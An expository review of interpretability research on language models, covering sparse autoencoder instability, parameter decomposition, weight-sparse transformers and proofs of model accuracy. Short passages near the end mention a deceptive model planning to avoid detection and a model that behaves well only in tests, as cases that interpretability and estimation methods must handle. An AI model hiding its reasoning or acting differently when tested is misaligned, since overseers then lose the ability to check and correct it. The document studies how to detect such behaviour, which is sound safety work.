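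To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a first one. The second SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to describe each feature. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

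This shows that many features have recognisable parts, but not that those parts make up the whole feature. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The other 45% may well include whatever distinguishes Einstein from any other famous German scientist.

The same pressure to use fewer active entries causes feature absorption. The token "short" always starts with S, so an SAE can represent both the token and its first letter with one entry that includes part of the "starts with S" direction. The general "starts with S" entry then stays inactive on "short", even though the model represents the first letter. The general entry's label seems right on nearly every example where it is active, so inspecting those examples does not reveal the problem. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the entry with a linear probe for the same concept, which would still respond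 to "short".

### Concepts that lie along curves

Splitting and disagreement between seeds are easier to understand if some concepts are not single directions. Leask and colleagues cite a group of GPT-2 features whose reconstructions of the weekday names form a ring. An SAE can only approximate such a ring by spreading entries around it, and it can place them in many ways.

Suppose the activations lie all around a circle, and one SAE has entries at 0, 120 and 240 degrees while another has them at 60, 180 and 300. Either set can reproduce every point on the circle exactly, using at most two entries at a time, and by symmetry the average sparsity penalty is the same. But each entry has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with its nearest neighbours in the other set. A researcher using the usual cut-off of 0.7 would conclude that the SAEs had learned completely different features, although both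 describe the same circle. In an SAE with twelve entries for the circle, each would cover a narrower arc. The original features would seem to have split, but the SAE would have found no new concept.

Usha Bhalla and colleagues make this argument more generally in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). As Gerasimov and colleagues describe their argument, a concept with several dimensions can have several valid sets of SAE features, so we should expect SAEs trained with different seeds to disagree.

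Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related idea by training SAEs from several seeds on artificial data that mixed 80 features in general directions with 20 confined to a plane. The 80 reappeared almost every time, but the 20 did so in about a quarter of runs. The SAEs did still find the low-dimensional region that the 20 shared.

The unstable features of GPT-2 show a similar pattern. They span fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions found with one seed describe the unstable features from other seeds well. But they still span about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or more than 450, while a plane or a circle spans only two. The evidence is consistent with many small shared structures but does not identify them, and Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms may cause some of the instability.

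### Good scores on a model that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs can score well even on random transformers. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For some of the random versions, they replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge which tokens each feature was active on.

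The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest. When Heap and colleagues ran a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, scores fell almost to chance. A random network thus seems to need only a consistent vector for each token to produce features that are easy to describe.

The features themselves differed. One feature in an untrained model was active on the word "trainers", while one in the trained model was active on words such as "development" in texts about the economy. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. This variety increased from layer to layer in the trained model but stayed low in the random ones. They conclude that average description scores are a poor test of whether an SAE has found something the model learned, but they do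 not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

Comparing SAEs across seeds shows the difference more clearly. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, description scores could still be high, but the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply. Reproducibility therefore depends on something the model learned in training. Researchers would still have to intervene on the model to show that it uses a reproducible feature.

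### Several circuits in one small network

Ambiguity can also arise without learned dictionaries. Maxime Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), listed all the candidate explanations for some tiny networks that compute logical functions. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the tests of causal abstraction.

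An artificial example shows how this happens even without a flexible map. A network should answer yes if exactly one of its inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, is 1. It has four neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),$$
$$h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

Its output is $\tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 + h_2 + h_3 - 2h_4)$, and it answers yes if this is above 0.25.

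| Inputs | $h_1 + h_2$ | $h_3 - 2h_4$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we remove $h_3$ and $h_4$, the output is 0.5 or 0 and every answer is still right. The same is true if we remove $h_1$ and $h_2$ instead. One circuit checks whether either input is larger than the other, and the other checks whether at least one input is 1 but not both. Either circuit is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary. The network does both, so the two explanations are compatible, but it would be a mistake to present either one as the whole mechanism.

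The circuit made of $h_3$ and $h_4$ is also open to interpretation. The neuron $h_3$ might represent "at least one input is 1" or the number of 1s. Swapping the neurons' values between inputs distinguishes these interpretations only if we look at the exact output rather than just the yes-or-no answer. With the inputs 1 and 0, the circuit outputs 0.5. Replacing $h_3$ with its value for the inputs 1 and 1 raises the output to 1, which only the counting interpretation predicts.

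### What survives a change of dictionary

Disagreement between SAEs is harmless if they only describe the same thing in different coordinates. A map can use north and east as its axes, or north-east and south-east. Each town's coordinates change, but the towns and the distances between them stay the same. The two SAEs in the circle example agree on every point of the circle in this way. Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the model's true features.

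Some explanations are still better than others, and one way to choose is by simplicity, but the result depends on how simplicity is measured. A sparsity penalty, which is one such measure, favours a dictionary of nine coloured shapes over one of three colours and three shapes, because each input then activates one feature instead of two. If one also counts the length of the dictionary, the preference reverses, because six entries take less space to write down than nine, while naming one of nine combinations takes as much information as naming one of three colours and one of three shapes.

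Prediction is a better reason to prefer the six entries. If green triangles never appeared in training, the six entries can still describe one, but the SAE with an entry for each combination may have no entry for it. New combinations, finer measurements of the output and interventions can therefore all help to choose between explanations that fit familiar data equally well.

The claims that researchers make with dictionaries differ in how well they hold up:

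| Claim | Does it survive a change of dictionary? |
|---|---|
| Swapping the model's representation of Texas for California changes its answer | Mostly, because the test is on the model's output, and the two-step explanation also held for neurons in Llama |
| These activations vary within a particular region or along a curve | Often, even if the individual entries differ |
| This entry is one of the model's features | Only if it reappears with other seeds, and even then it may have parts |
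| The concept is absent because its entry is inactive | No, since another entry may have absorbed it |
| The model takes seven steps to get from one concept to another | No, since cross-layer transcoders can merge those steps |

Researchers can test the third claim directly by training more SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, kept the ones that reappeared most often, and briefly trained a new SAE that started from them. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. This method requires several training runs instead of one, and that brief training made some of the chosen features less reproducible, apparently because less stable directions help with reconstruction.

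## Making the weights themselves readable

A dictionary whose entries reappear in every training run may still describe the text as much as it describes the model. The weights produce activations from a particular text, so patterns in the activations come from both the weights and the text. This is probably why Heap and colleagues' SAEs could score well on random networks. According to Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, SAEs decode the inputs and outputs of a model's computations on a dataset, but not the model itself.

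Suppose a layer passes its input on unchanged. A transcoder trained on texts about animals might describe it with one feature for dogs and another for cats, and a larger transcoder might have one for each breed, even though the layer does the same thing to every input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, use such a layer to argue that a transcoder's dictionary of features can keep growing without revealing anything new about the computation.

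*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin, Sharkey, Bushnaq and four others, 2026) adds a practical reason for studying the weights. A transcoder has a different form from the layer it imitates, so an explanation based on a transcoder is hard to turn into a precise change to the model's weights. It is also hard to predict whether the explanation will hold for other kinds of text.

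### Splitting a matrix into parts

Since single weights depend on arbitrary choices of scale and coordinates, the natural unit is a pattern across many weights. Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix as a sum of such patterns:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top.$$

Each term is a rank-one matrix that responds to one direction of the input, $V_c$, and outputs a multiple of one direction, $U_c$. Rotating the residual stream changes the numbers in $U_c$ and $V_c$, but the term still performs the same operation. The terms can outnumber the rows or columns of the weight matrix, which allows for superposition.

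For example, this small matrix is the sum of two parts:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Part A reads (1, 1) and writes (1, 2), while part B reads (1, −1) and writes (2, −1). Suppose the layer receives only multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1). For the input (1, 1), part A writes (2, 4) and part B writes nothing, so we can delete all or half of B without changing the output. For (1, −1), we can delete A instead.

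Splitting the matrix into its two columns would also give two rank-one parts. For the input (1, 1), the first column contributes (3, 1) and the second contributes (−1, 3). The layer needs both to produce (2, 4), and halving the second column would change the output to (2.5, 2.5). Parameter decomposition uses A and B because each input then needs one part instead of two.

The preference would reverse if the layer received multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1), because each of those inputs needs only one column. The choice of parts therefore still depends on the data, but the parts must add up to the model's weights whatever the data is. SAEs have no comparable constraint.

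### Learning which parts an input needs

In a real model, nobody knows in advance which parts an input needs. Researchers therefore train an auxiliary network to give each part $c$ a causal importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 for each input $x$. An importance of 1 means that the part must stay, and 0 means that one can remove any amount of it. To test these values, they multiply each part by

$$m_c = g_c(x) + (1 - g_c(x))\,r_c,$$

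where $r_c$ can be any number from 0 to 1. If $W'$ is the sum of the parts after this step, training makes a combination of three losses small:

$$\lVert W - \textstyle\sum_c U_c V_c^\top \rVert^2, \qquad D\big(f(x; W'),\, f(x; W)\big), \qquad \textstyle\sum_c g_c(x)^p.$$

The first is zero when the parts add up to the original weights. The second measures how much the model's output changes after the removals. The third keeps importances low, since otherwise the auxiliary network could give every part an importance of 1.

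Removing all the unneeded parts at once is not enough. Braun and colleagues imagine a decomposition with a separate part for every training text, built to produce the right output for that text alone. Keeping only that part would give a perfect output, but the decomposition would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about the model. The random values of $r_c$ prevent this because they leave some of the other texts' parts partly in place, which would ruin the output.

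The same requirement should prevent feature splitting. Braun and colleagues trained decompositions with half, twice and four times the usual number of available parts, and the number in use stayed about the same. Their transcoders, by contrast, used more features when more were available.

### From full copies to adversarial removal

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), came out in January 2025. Bushnaq and two colleagues, who had all worked on APD, list three weaknesses. Each part took up as much memory as the whole network. Researchers had to choose in advance how many parts an input could use, and the method found the right parts only for a narrow range of choices. APD also estimated each part's importance from gradients, which measure the effect of a very small change and are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a part.

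Their stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from June 2025, uses rank-one matrices instead of full-sized parts. To judge which parts matter, it learns an importance for each one and removes parts at random, instead of using gradients. They tested it on toy networks with known mechanisms. In a network that stores five features in two dimensions, SPD found the five correct directions at 99.3% of their true length on average, while APD had shrunk them to about 90%. When they added a matrix that only copies the two dimensions, SPD described it with two parts, although five features pass through it.

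SPD contradicted APD on a network with 50 neurons that had learned to compute 100 simple functions. APD had split the neurons' output matrix into about 100 parts, one per function, but SPD found a single mechanism made of 50 rank-one pieces that the network uses together. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's result to a badly chosen setting, but SPD also splits the matrix roughly this way if the penalty on importance is too high. The error is easy to notice on a toy network, but nobody knows the right answer for a language model.

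In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to transformers by letting the importance of a part at one token depend on the other tokens. They first decomposed a two-layer transformer trained to find an earlier copy of the current token and repeat what followed it. Each query and key matrix needed only one part, but the second layer's value matrix needed 11, presumably because it has to carry the identity of any of 128 tokens.

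They then decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. Suppressing one or two parts in the first MLP made the correct sport much less likely for one athlete and hardly affected the other. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete, so the edit affected only the association from athlete to sport.

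One of the two main changes in Braun and colleagues' May 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), is an added search for the combination of removals that damages the output most, because random removals may miss a harmful combination. VPD searches by repeatedly adjusting the values of $r_c$ to increase the damage.

The other change is a penalty on parts that are important too often. If two parts write in the same direction, their sum is also a rank-one matrix:

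$$U V_1^\top + U V_2^\top = U (V_1 + V_2)^\top.$$

Suppose the model needs one of these parts on 1% of tokens and the other on a different 1%. Merging them gives one part that the model needs on 2% of tokens, and the average number of important parts per token stays the same. The new penalty grows slightly faster than in proportion to how often a part is important, so it is lower when the two parts stay separate.

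### A decomposed language model

Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million weights. They allowed for 38,912 parts, but only 9,972 were in use. On average, about 205 of these are important at each token.

The parts compress the model little, if at all. A part of an attention matrix takes 1,536 numbers and a part of an MLP matrix takes 3,840, so all 9,972 parts take between 15 and 38 million. They help because a researcher can ignore about 98% of them for any one token, provided the importances are right.

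To check this, the team measured how well the model still predicted text with different parts in place. They also expressed each result as the share of the original training run the model had needed to predict text equally well.

| What remains in the matrices | Loss | Share of training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important parts and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
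| Only parts with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Removing the supposedly unimportant parts raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.95, so they clearly contribute something. Braun and colleagues compare these figures with the 10% that OpenAI's SAE recovered for a single layer of GPT-4. That comparison may make VPD look better than it is, because GPT-4 is much larger and was trained for far longer.

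The adversarial test shows that removing some combinations of "unimportant" parts ruins the model, which is a bigger problem. The adversary may only remove parts that the importance network has marked as removable. The divergence between the outputs, which is zero when they are identical, is 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 25.3 after 160 steps and 40.2 after 320.

Braun and colleagues want better robustness but doubt that perfect robustness is the ideal, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from parts that are irrelevant in normal use. They suggest requiring only enough robustness for the removals that researchers will actually carry out. This standard is sensible for editing a model, but less so for combining explanations of single texts into an account of the whole model. Combining explanations was the main reason for requiring that parts be removable in any combination,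 and the team does not know how much robustness it takes.

VPD's parts were about as easy to interpret as features from ordinary transcoders in one test, where a language model received several texts on which a part was important and one on which it was not, and had to pick the odd one out. VPD also preserved the original model's predictions better than transcoders for the same number of active units. However, VPD trains directly on the model's output, while ordinary transcoders are trained to imitate one layer at a time. With the same training objective, VPD no longer had a consistent advantage, though it did less badly than the transcoders when evaluated on a different objective.

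Parameter decomposition also depends on the random seed. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) report that the best matches between the parts of two full decompositions of this model, run from different seeds, have an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. Paulo and Belrose required a similarity of 0.7 to count two SAE features as a match. Some of the difference may be harmless, since parts that the model always uses together can divide the same mechanism in many ways. But requiring the parts to sum to the true weights has not made the decomposition unique.

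### Attention across several heads

VPD treats attention matrices like any others, so a part can extend across several heads, and most query and key parts do. If $Q$ and $K$ mark the parts of a head's query and key matrices, the combined matrix that determines its attention scores is

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{c,c'} V_{Q,c}\,\big(U_{Q,c}^\top U_{K,c'}\big)\,V_{K,c'}^\top,$$

apart from a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. Each score is therefore a sum over pairs of one query part and one key part, much like Kamath and colleagues' pairs of SAE features but with far fewer candidates. In the second layer here, only 15 query parts and 48 key parts are in use, so there are at most 720 pairs.

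One of these pairs makes several heads attend to the most recent tokens. The model uses the pair's query part on 96.7% of tokens and its key part on 99.8%. Removing this query part sharply reduces attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query part has little effect. The same query part also pairs with a different key part, which is important on punctuation, line breaks and similar tokens. Together, they make heads attend to the last boundary between phrases.

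Another query part activates strongly on most forms of "to be", including the "is" in "she is". But it is usually important only after "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is a problem", because it has a matching key part only in those cases. Its activations alone would therefore be misleading about its role. The mechanism is also rather crude, since it can connect a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

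### The princess and her crown

The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". To find out why, Braun and colleagues searched for the smallest set of parts that would still predict the word. Without the adversary, they found six parts on two paths. One path runs from "princess" to "lost" and carries the information that a princess is female. The other starts from the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely to come next.

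The explanation is easy to understand, and with only these six parts the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. But when an adversary chose how much of the other parts to leave in place, that probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts can produce the word, but they do not suppress the parts that would produce other words.

When the search included the adversary, the graph needed 150 parts, and the worst removals still lowered the probability to 0.443. For "The prince lost his crown", the team found 160 parts, 95 of which appear at the same positions in the princess graph. They did not try to interpret either graph completely.

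The six-part graph would pass the usual test of sufficiency, and Braun and colleagues suspect that many published circuits are incomplete in the same way. But a circuit that fails under the worst partial removals may still correctly describe the main path to an answer. In the princess example, the 150-part graph contains the same two main paths as the six-part graph, so the smaller graph seems incomplete rather than wrong.

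One part on the path from "princess" also responds to scientific texts, so decomposing the weights has not eliminated all polysemantic units. The graph shows how strongly one part influences another on a given text, but not the function that connects them, so it can't be run as an algorithm. The team therefore says it has not yet fully explained the model's computation.

The researchers did manage to edit a weight matrix by hand. One part in the third layer matters after the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". Changing the direction it writes made the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. A small trained add-on to the matrix did the same with fewer side effects when trained on 947 examples. The researchers acknowledge that they picked an easy case, but they knew which weights to change and roughly what would happen, which is more than most explanations of a language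 model provide.

### Decomposing only what one needs

Fully decomposing even a small model takes a great deal of computation, so Vigouroux and Sharkey decompose only the mechanisms that a model uses on chosen texts. Christensen and Smith did this by training on the chosen texts alone, which left the parts unconstrained in directions that those texts never use. Vigouroux and Sharkey also train on ordinary text, and they put everything the model does not need for the chosen texts into one large remainder. The remainder stays in place on ordinary text, but an adversary may remove it on the chosen texts.

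After checking the method on toy networks, they applied it to Braun and colleagues' model with two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers normally complete with "np" and "pd". Of the 77 parts in the decomposition, 69 closely match a part found by decomposing one of the lines separately. They also extracted the parts that the model uses for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the computation used for the full decomposition. A model made of only these 1,638 parts behaves similarly to the original on CSS but fails on other languages.

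The most convincing experiment used a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside its embedding. The researchers chose two pairs of parts, each with one part specific to numpy and one specific to pandas, and swapped the output directions within each pair. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. Training had not optimised the parts for such a swap. The team tried it only on these two pairs, so the result is unlikely to be a lucky pick from many attempts.

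Vigouroux and Sharkey caution that short memorised sequences are easy targets for the method. If several mechanisms do the same job, it may find only some of them and leave the others in the remainder. Someone who used it to erase dangerous knowledge might therefore leave some of the mechanisms for that knowledge intact.

### Mechanisms that are always in use

One objection to this approach is that it works only if each mechanism matters for a small share of tokens, and many of a transformer's mechanisms may not be that sparse. Those that matter most for safety, such as planning how to avoid detection, might be active almost constantly in a deceptive model.

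The researchers reply that VPD can find mechanisms that are nearly always active, such as the pair of parts that attends to recent tokens. They concede that it would have trouble separating several mechanisms in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token. In the two-part example above, if every input needed both A and B, the penalty on importance would be the same for the pair as for the two columns, so it would not favor either. In principle, even occasional differences in when the model uses two mechanisms are enough to separate them, but nobody has tested whether training would find the separation in a large model.

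### Training a model with few connections

Developers can train a model to be easier to read instead of taking apart a finished one, an approach Barez and colleagues classify as interpretability by design. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers this way on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

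A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so spreading a concept over many coordinates is inefficient. The zero weights also make the coordinates less arbitrary, because rotating the residual stream would make most of those weights nonzero. But one can still reorder the neurons.

The team tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the model fixed at its average activations. Each connection in these circuits is a single weight. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

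The circuit for closing strings has just nine connections. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. The circuit's four components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so it seems possible to understand all of their connections, not only the nine this task uses.

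Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. If this explanation is right, the average should fall as a list gets longer, and the model should start to treat nested lists as if they were not nested. The complete model made the predicted mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An explanation that predicts a previously unknown failure deserves more confidence than one that only reproduces correct answers. But each of these circuits took a researcher about a day to interpret, and the team had picked three that looked simple.

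### What sparse weights cost

At a fixed size, a model with fewer nonzero weights is easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both interpretability and prediction. However, Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call these models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think the models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones.

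They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models before every attention module and MLP. Training rewarded accurate translations, and also rewarded the sparse model if the output stayed the same when part of the computation switched from one model to the other.

The team calls its results with bridges preliminary. Each bridge can be seen as an SAE whose features are the sparse model's activations, so the doubts about SAEs and replacement models apply here too. Even if someone understood the sparse model completely, it might reach the ordinary model's answers in a different way. Switching between the models partway through a computation is a useful test because it requires their intermediate results to match as well as their final outputs.

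### Single weights or better parts

Weight-sparse models come closest to having individually meaningful weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of their nonzero weights have explanations of their own, far higher than in the ordinary models used as controls. Most of the other weights are zero and need no explanation, so a large share of such a model is readable weight by weight. This result does not carry over to the ordinary models that people use, and a bridge from a sparse model to an ordinary one would leave the ordinary model's weights unchanged.

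Parameter decomposition applies to ordinary models, but it does not give each weight a meaning. In the two-part example, the 3 in the top left corner is the sum of a 1 from part A and a 2 from part B, which are unrelated. In Braun and colleagues' model, a typical matrix has about 400 parts in use, so a typical weight is the sum of about 400 contributions. Their decomposition also leaves out the embedding, which contains more than half of the model's 67 million weights.

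VPD therefore offers larger units, which are probably what a person needs anyway. In Creel's terms, a part contributes to structural transparency because it links a role in the algorithm to particular weights, and researchers can test that link by editing the weights. It is less certain that the parts are the model's own mechanisms. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges in a footnote that this assumes networks beyond toy models have such mechanisms at all. The disagreement between seeds is a reason to leave open whether even successfully edited parts are the model's own mechanisms.

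## How much must be understood to prove something about a model

The adversary that Braun and colleagues used could ruin a model by removing supposedly unimportant parts, but its search covered only some combinations of those parts. A proof is the strictest test of a partial explanation because it has to cover all of them. To prove that a model is at least 90% accurate, researchers must assume that any part they cannot explain does as much harm as possible. An ordinary ablation is milder, because it replaces the unexplained part with an average or a value from another prompt.

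In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) call the worst-case assumption "pessimal ablation". They tried it on 151 tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

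### Finding the largest of four numbers

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Its attention score rises by about 1.24 each time the number goes up by one, so after the softmax a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. If the input is 20, 17, 17 and 17, the 20 gets about 93% of the attention. If the 17s are changed to 19s, the 20 gets only about 53%.

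The simplest proof is to run the model on every input. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the model works, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations.

A shorter proof uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average. Roughly, a mixture of smaller numbers cannot push the model further toward a wrong answer than repeating the most harmful of them would. For the input 3, 17, 50 and 20, the proof only needs to check inputs made up of 50, the final 20 and one other number from the list. The number of cases is then on the order of $64^3$ instead of $64^4$.

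The shortest proofs also use what the researchers learned about attention. Since the head pays little attention to numbers well below the largest, a proof can group these numbers together and assume the model copies the most harmful one. It counts the answer as wrong whenever another number is too close to the largest for this to work. In one model, that rule alone marked the answers to about 7% of the inputs as wrong.

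| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check one smaller number at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Treat numbers well below the largest together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with each part's worst case taken separately | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last row shows how a proof can lose accuracy by combining worst cases that never occur together. Suppose one part of a model adds $k$ to a score and another subtracts $k$, where $k$ depends on the input and lies between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but the first part can be as low as 0 and the second as low as −10, so a proof that bounds them separately has to allow for a total of −10. Moving the shared quantity into one of the parts before looking for the worst case avoids this, but requires knowing what the parts share.

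The savings are much larger for longer inputs. With 20 numbers, trying every input would take about $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The second proof still established an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

Testing the model on 10,000 random inputs would usually give its accuracy to within about 0.06 percentage points. A proof offers certainty, and it also gives a way to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this use, since a tight bound indicates an accurate explanation and a short proof indicates a simple one. Gross and colleagues found some support for this among proofs that replaced the attention scores with a single rank-one pattern, where the bounds were tighter for models whose scores were closer to that pattern. But across all 102 of their proof strategies, those that used more understanding tended to give worse bounds, because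 they compressed the model more and lost more detail. The grades are therefore only useful for comparing proofs of similar length.

### Small errors that add up

Suppose an output contains 10,000 unexplained contributions, each either 0.01 or −0.01. Their total is typically about 1 in size if the signs are random, because most of the contributions cancel, but it is 100 in size if all the signs agree. A proof has to use the bound of 100 unless it includes a demonstration that the contributions cancel, and the obvious way to demonstrate that is to add them all up, which is the work a short proof is supposed to avoid. The looseness also multiplies across layers, so a bound that becomes 100 times too loose at each of three layers is a million times too loose at the end.

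Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention scores, which come from multiplying four matrices. After they removed the strongest patterns from each matrix, the rest looked like noise. In the model they studied most closely, the noise changes the difference between two numbers' scores by less than 1.85. On the same scale, each step up in number adds about 7, so the noise is harmless. Proving this without multiplying the matrices is difficult:

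| How one bounds the noise | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four matrices and look | 1.85 |
| Multiply them, then use only the most the product can stretch a vector | 10.7 |
| Find the most each matrix can stretch a vector, and multiply these figures | 43 |
| Follow the largest differences through the matrices one by one | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 |

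The scores for 0 and 63 differ by only about 440, so the last bound would allow noise larger than the mechanism's whole effect. Even the bound of 97 weakens the proof. When the researchers used this kind of bound instead of multiplying out the query and key matrices, the average accuracy they could prove across the models fell from 67.5% to 31.6%.

They call such errors "structureless" and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up. If so, better interpretability would not solve the problem. A researcher could understand every part of a model that has a purpose and still be unable to prove much about the model, because the rest is harmless only by something like chance, and confirming that requires checking it number by number.

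### A neuron layer as the area under a curve

A model with neurons is harder to treat this way because each neuron applies a nonlinear function. Yip and colleagues managed it for one layer of the "pizza" networks, which add numbers by averaging points on a circle and then doubling the angle. They noticed that the 512 neurons double the angle in much the same way as one estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles.

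As in the simpler networks that He and colleagues explained, each neuron roughly doubles the shift $\phi$ of its input wave, and the shifts are spread fairly evenly around the circle. For a wave with $w$ radians per unit, the sum over the neurons therefore approximates an integral that has a simple answer:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

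The right-hand side, apart from the constant, is the pizza formula without the factor that depends on $a-b$. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, whose width comes from the neuron's weights.

This lets us bound the error without trying any inputs. For the part of ReLU that does the doubling, the curve's slope is never steeper than 2 in either direction. A rectangle 0.06 wide that matches the curve at its middle is therefore off by at most $0.06^2/2$, or 0.0018, whatever $a$, $b$ and $c$ are. Adding up these limits takes one step per neuron, instead of one per neuron for every pair of numbers. Yip and colleagues also add a small allowance for output shifts that are not exactly twice the input shift.

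In Yip and colleagues' main network, the true error is 3–5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. The bounds they could prove are 48–70%, more than ten times the true error, though any bound under 100% is informative about the layer. The real rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and the resulting errors partly cancel. The team does not know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently, which is a milder form of the problem with noise in the attention scores. Their bound also covers only how well the layer approximates the integral, not how many sums the network gets right.

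The interpretation seems to hold fairly widely. In 100 of the 151 trained networks, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency, which the rectangle account requires.

### Estimates instead of guarantees

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might settle for claims about the typical case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has been developing such claims since 2022 and calls them heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument treats quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise.

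The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability is $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three separately takes about three million samples, while observing the catastrophe directly would take around $10^{18}$. But if the three conditions have a common cause, the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A heuristic argument that misses the common cause can be revised when someone points it out, but its estimate is wrong until then.

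ARC wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", a term it has not yet formally defined, meaning that they follow from the model's structure and never assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a model's known structure suggests an average output of 0, but it outputs 1 on 100 test inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would adjust only for those 100 inputs and stay close to 0 until there was an explanation for the other inputs. This is a sensible precaution if a model may have learned to behave well in tests.

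People do not have to understand the explanation. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, at most about as long as the network itself, that would let an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling does in the same time. ARC expects many of these explanations to be as incomprehensible to people as the weights.

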